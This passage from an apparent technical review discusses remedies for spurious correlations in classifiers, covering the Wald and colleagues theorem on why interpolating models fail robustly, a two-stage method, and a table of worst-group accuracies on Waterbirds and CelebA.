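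The method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, without any group labels. It also reduced memorisation on Waterbirds, since the final network's confidence in an example depended less on whether it had been trained on that example, and this dependence was about equal for majority and minority groups.

Bayat and colleagues show in a small example that a shift changes the final classifier if it grows in proportion to the norm of the weights. The shift in their benchmark loss, however, is fixed before the final network starts training, so it probably doesn't change the interpolating solution. By the same argument as for ι, a linear model trained long enough with this loss would still reach the ordinary max-margin classifier. In the benchmarks they also stopped training early, based on worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the results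 are good evidence for the combination of the shift and early stopping, but not for the shift alone.

### A setting where every interpolating rule fails

The theorem of Wald and colleagues covers settings where no choice of interpolating solution would help. Their data come from two sources, such as two hospitals. The input is

x = y·(μc + θ·μs) + noise,

where μc is the core direction, μs is a perpendicular spurious direction, and θ is the strength of the spurious correlation. It is 1 in the first source and some other value θ₂ in the second. The robust error is the highest error for any θ between −1 and 1.

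Under the theorem's conditions, any rule that meets a margin requirement on every training example has a robust error of at least 50%, while a method that accepts some training errors can make the robust error as small as desired. The theorem requires more than 65 examples from each source and a θ₂ that is not too negative. Wald and colleagues choose the signal strengths, the noise level and the number of features so that interpolation is easy. Even a simple average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, classifies every training example correctly with probability at least 99%.

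The 50% error follows from how a model fits examples in very high dimensions. The directions μc and μs are random, so only the part of the weights that is a sum of training examples is useful:

w = a₁·y₁·x⁽¹⁾ + … + aₙ·yₙ·x⁽ⁿ⁾.

The inputs are nearly perpendicular, so example i gets most of its margin from its own coefficient aᵢ. Fitting every example therefore requires mostly positive coefficients. If they add up to A₁ in the first source and A₂ in the second, the weights contain roughly

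(A₁ + A₂)·μc + (A₁ + θ₂·A₂)·μs.

With θ₂ = 0.5, positive sums can't cancel the spurious part. If the spurious signal is strong enough compared with the core signal, reversing the spurious correlation makes the classifier wrong at least half the time.

The two-stage method sets half of the data aside. It averages the remaining labelled inputs in each source to get one classifier per source, then uses the data it set aside to combine the two. The combination must give positive examples the same average score in both sources. For θ₂ = 0.5, it takes the second classifier minus half of the first:

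(μc + 0.5·μs) − 0.5·(μc + μs) = 0.5·μc.

The spurious part cancels, but the first source now has negative coefficients, so the model gets the examples that trained its first classifier wrong.

In simulations with 800 and 100 examples, five existing methods for reducing reliance on the spurious feature helped when there were few features. All five interpolated once there were enough features, and their robust accuracy then approached that of ordinary training. The two-stage method stayed accurate and did not interpolate.

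On Waterbirds, the researchers measured the gap between a model's miss rates for waterbirds on water and on land. They trained models on random features of a fixed, pretrained network, with a penalty on this gap. For a single classifier, the penalty reduced the gap until the model began to interpolate, at about 1,000 features, and then had no effect. With two stages, it reduced the gap by a modest 20% or so at every model size. This two-stage version reused the training data in the second stage instead of setting half aside.

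Other remedies do help interpolating models, which is compatible with the theorem. Subsampling and last-layer retraining don't require the final classifier to fit the whole training set. Puli and colleagues' equal-margin result applies when examples outnumber features, while Wald and colleagues' construction uses at least on the order of n² features. Training with group-dependent margins does fit every example. It can change the ratio of A₁ to A₂ but can't make either sum negative, so it can cancel the spurious part only if θ₂ is negative, as in Waterbirds, where the background misleads in the minority groups. When the correlation is fully reversed in the second source (θ₂ = −1), the theorem applies only if the first source is at least about 4,600 times as large as the second, but the majority in Waterbirds is only 19 times as large as the minority.

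### Which group labels each remedy needs

Group labels are often unavailable because someone has to identify the spurious feature and mark it on each example. The table includes Group DRO, a form of reweighting that keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. It usually needs a strong penalty or early stopping. The figures for the first three remedies come from Kirichenko and colleagues.

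| Remedy | Group labels for fitting | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | All training examples | 74.9% | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | All training examples | 74.9% | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | A small held-out set | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Group-dependent margins | All training examples | 68.1% | 76.7% |
| Margin control | None | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
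| Memorisation-aware training | None | 66.4% | 88.1% |

Results for ordinary training alone range from 66.4% to 74.9%, so small differences between studies mean little. The first three remedies also used validation group labels to choose settings, while the figures for margin control and memorisation-aware training come from runs without group labels. Wald and colleagues' two-stage method, which needs to know the source of each training example, doesn't appear because they reported a different measure.

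Choosing settings without group labels can make a remedy much less effective. On CivilComments, memorisation-aware training reached 74.0% with validation group labels but only 68.1% without them, barely above ordinary training at 67.2%. In Puli and colleagues' tests on CelebA, Just Train Twice fell from 75.2% to 53.3% without the labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has a group-labelled validation set should use it to fit the model as well as to tune it.
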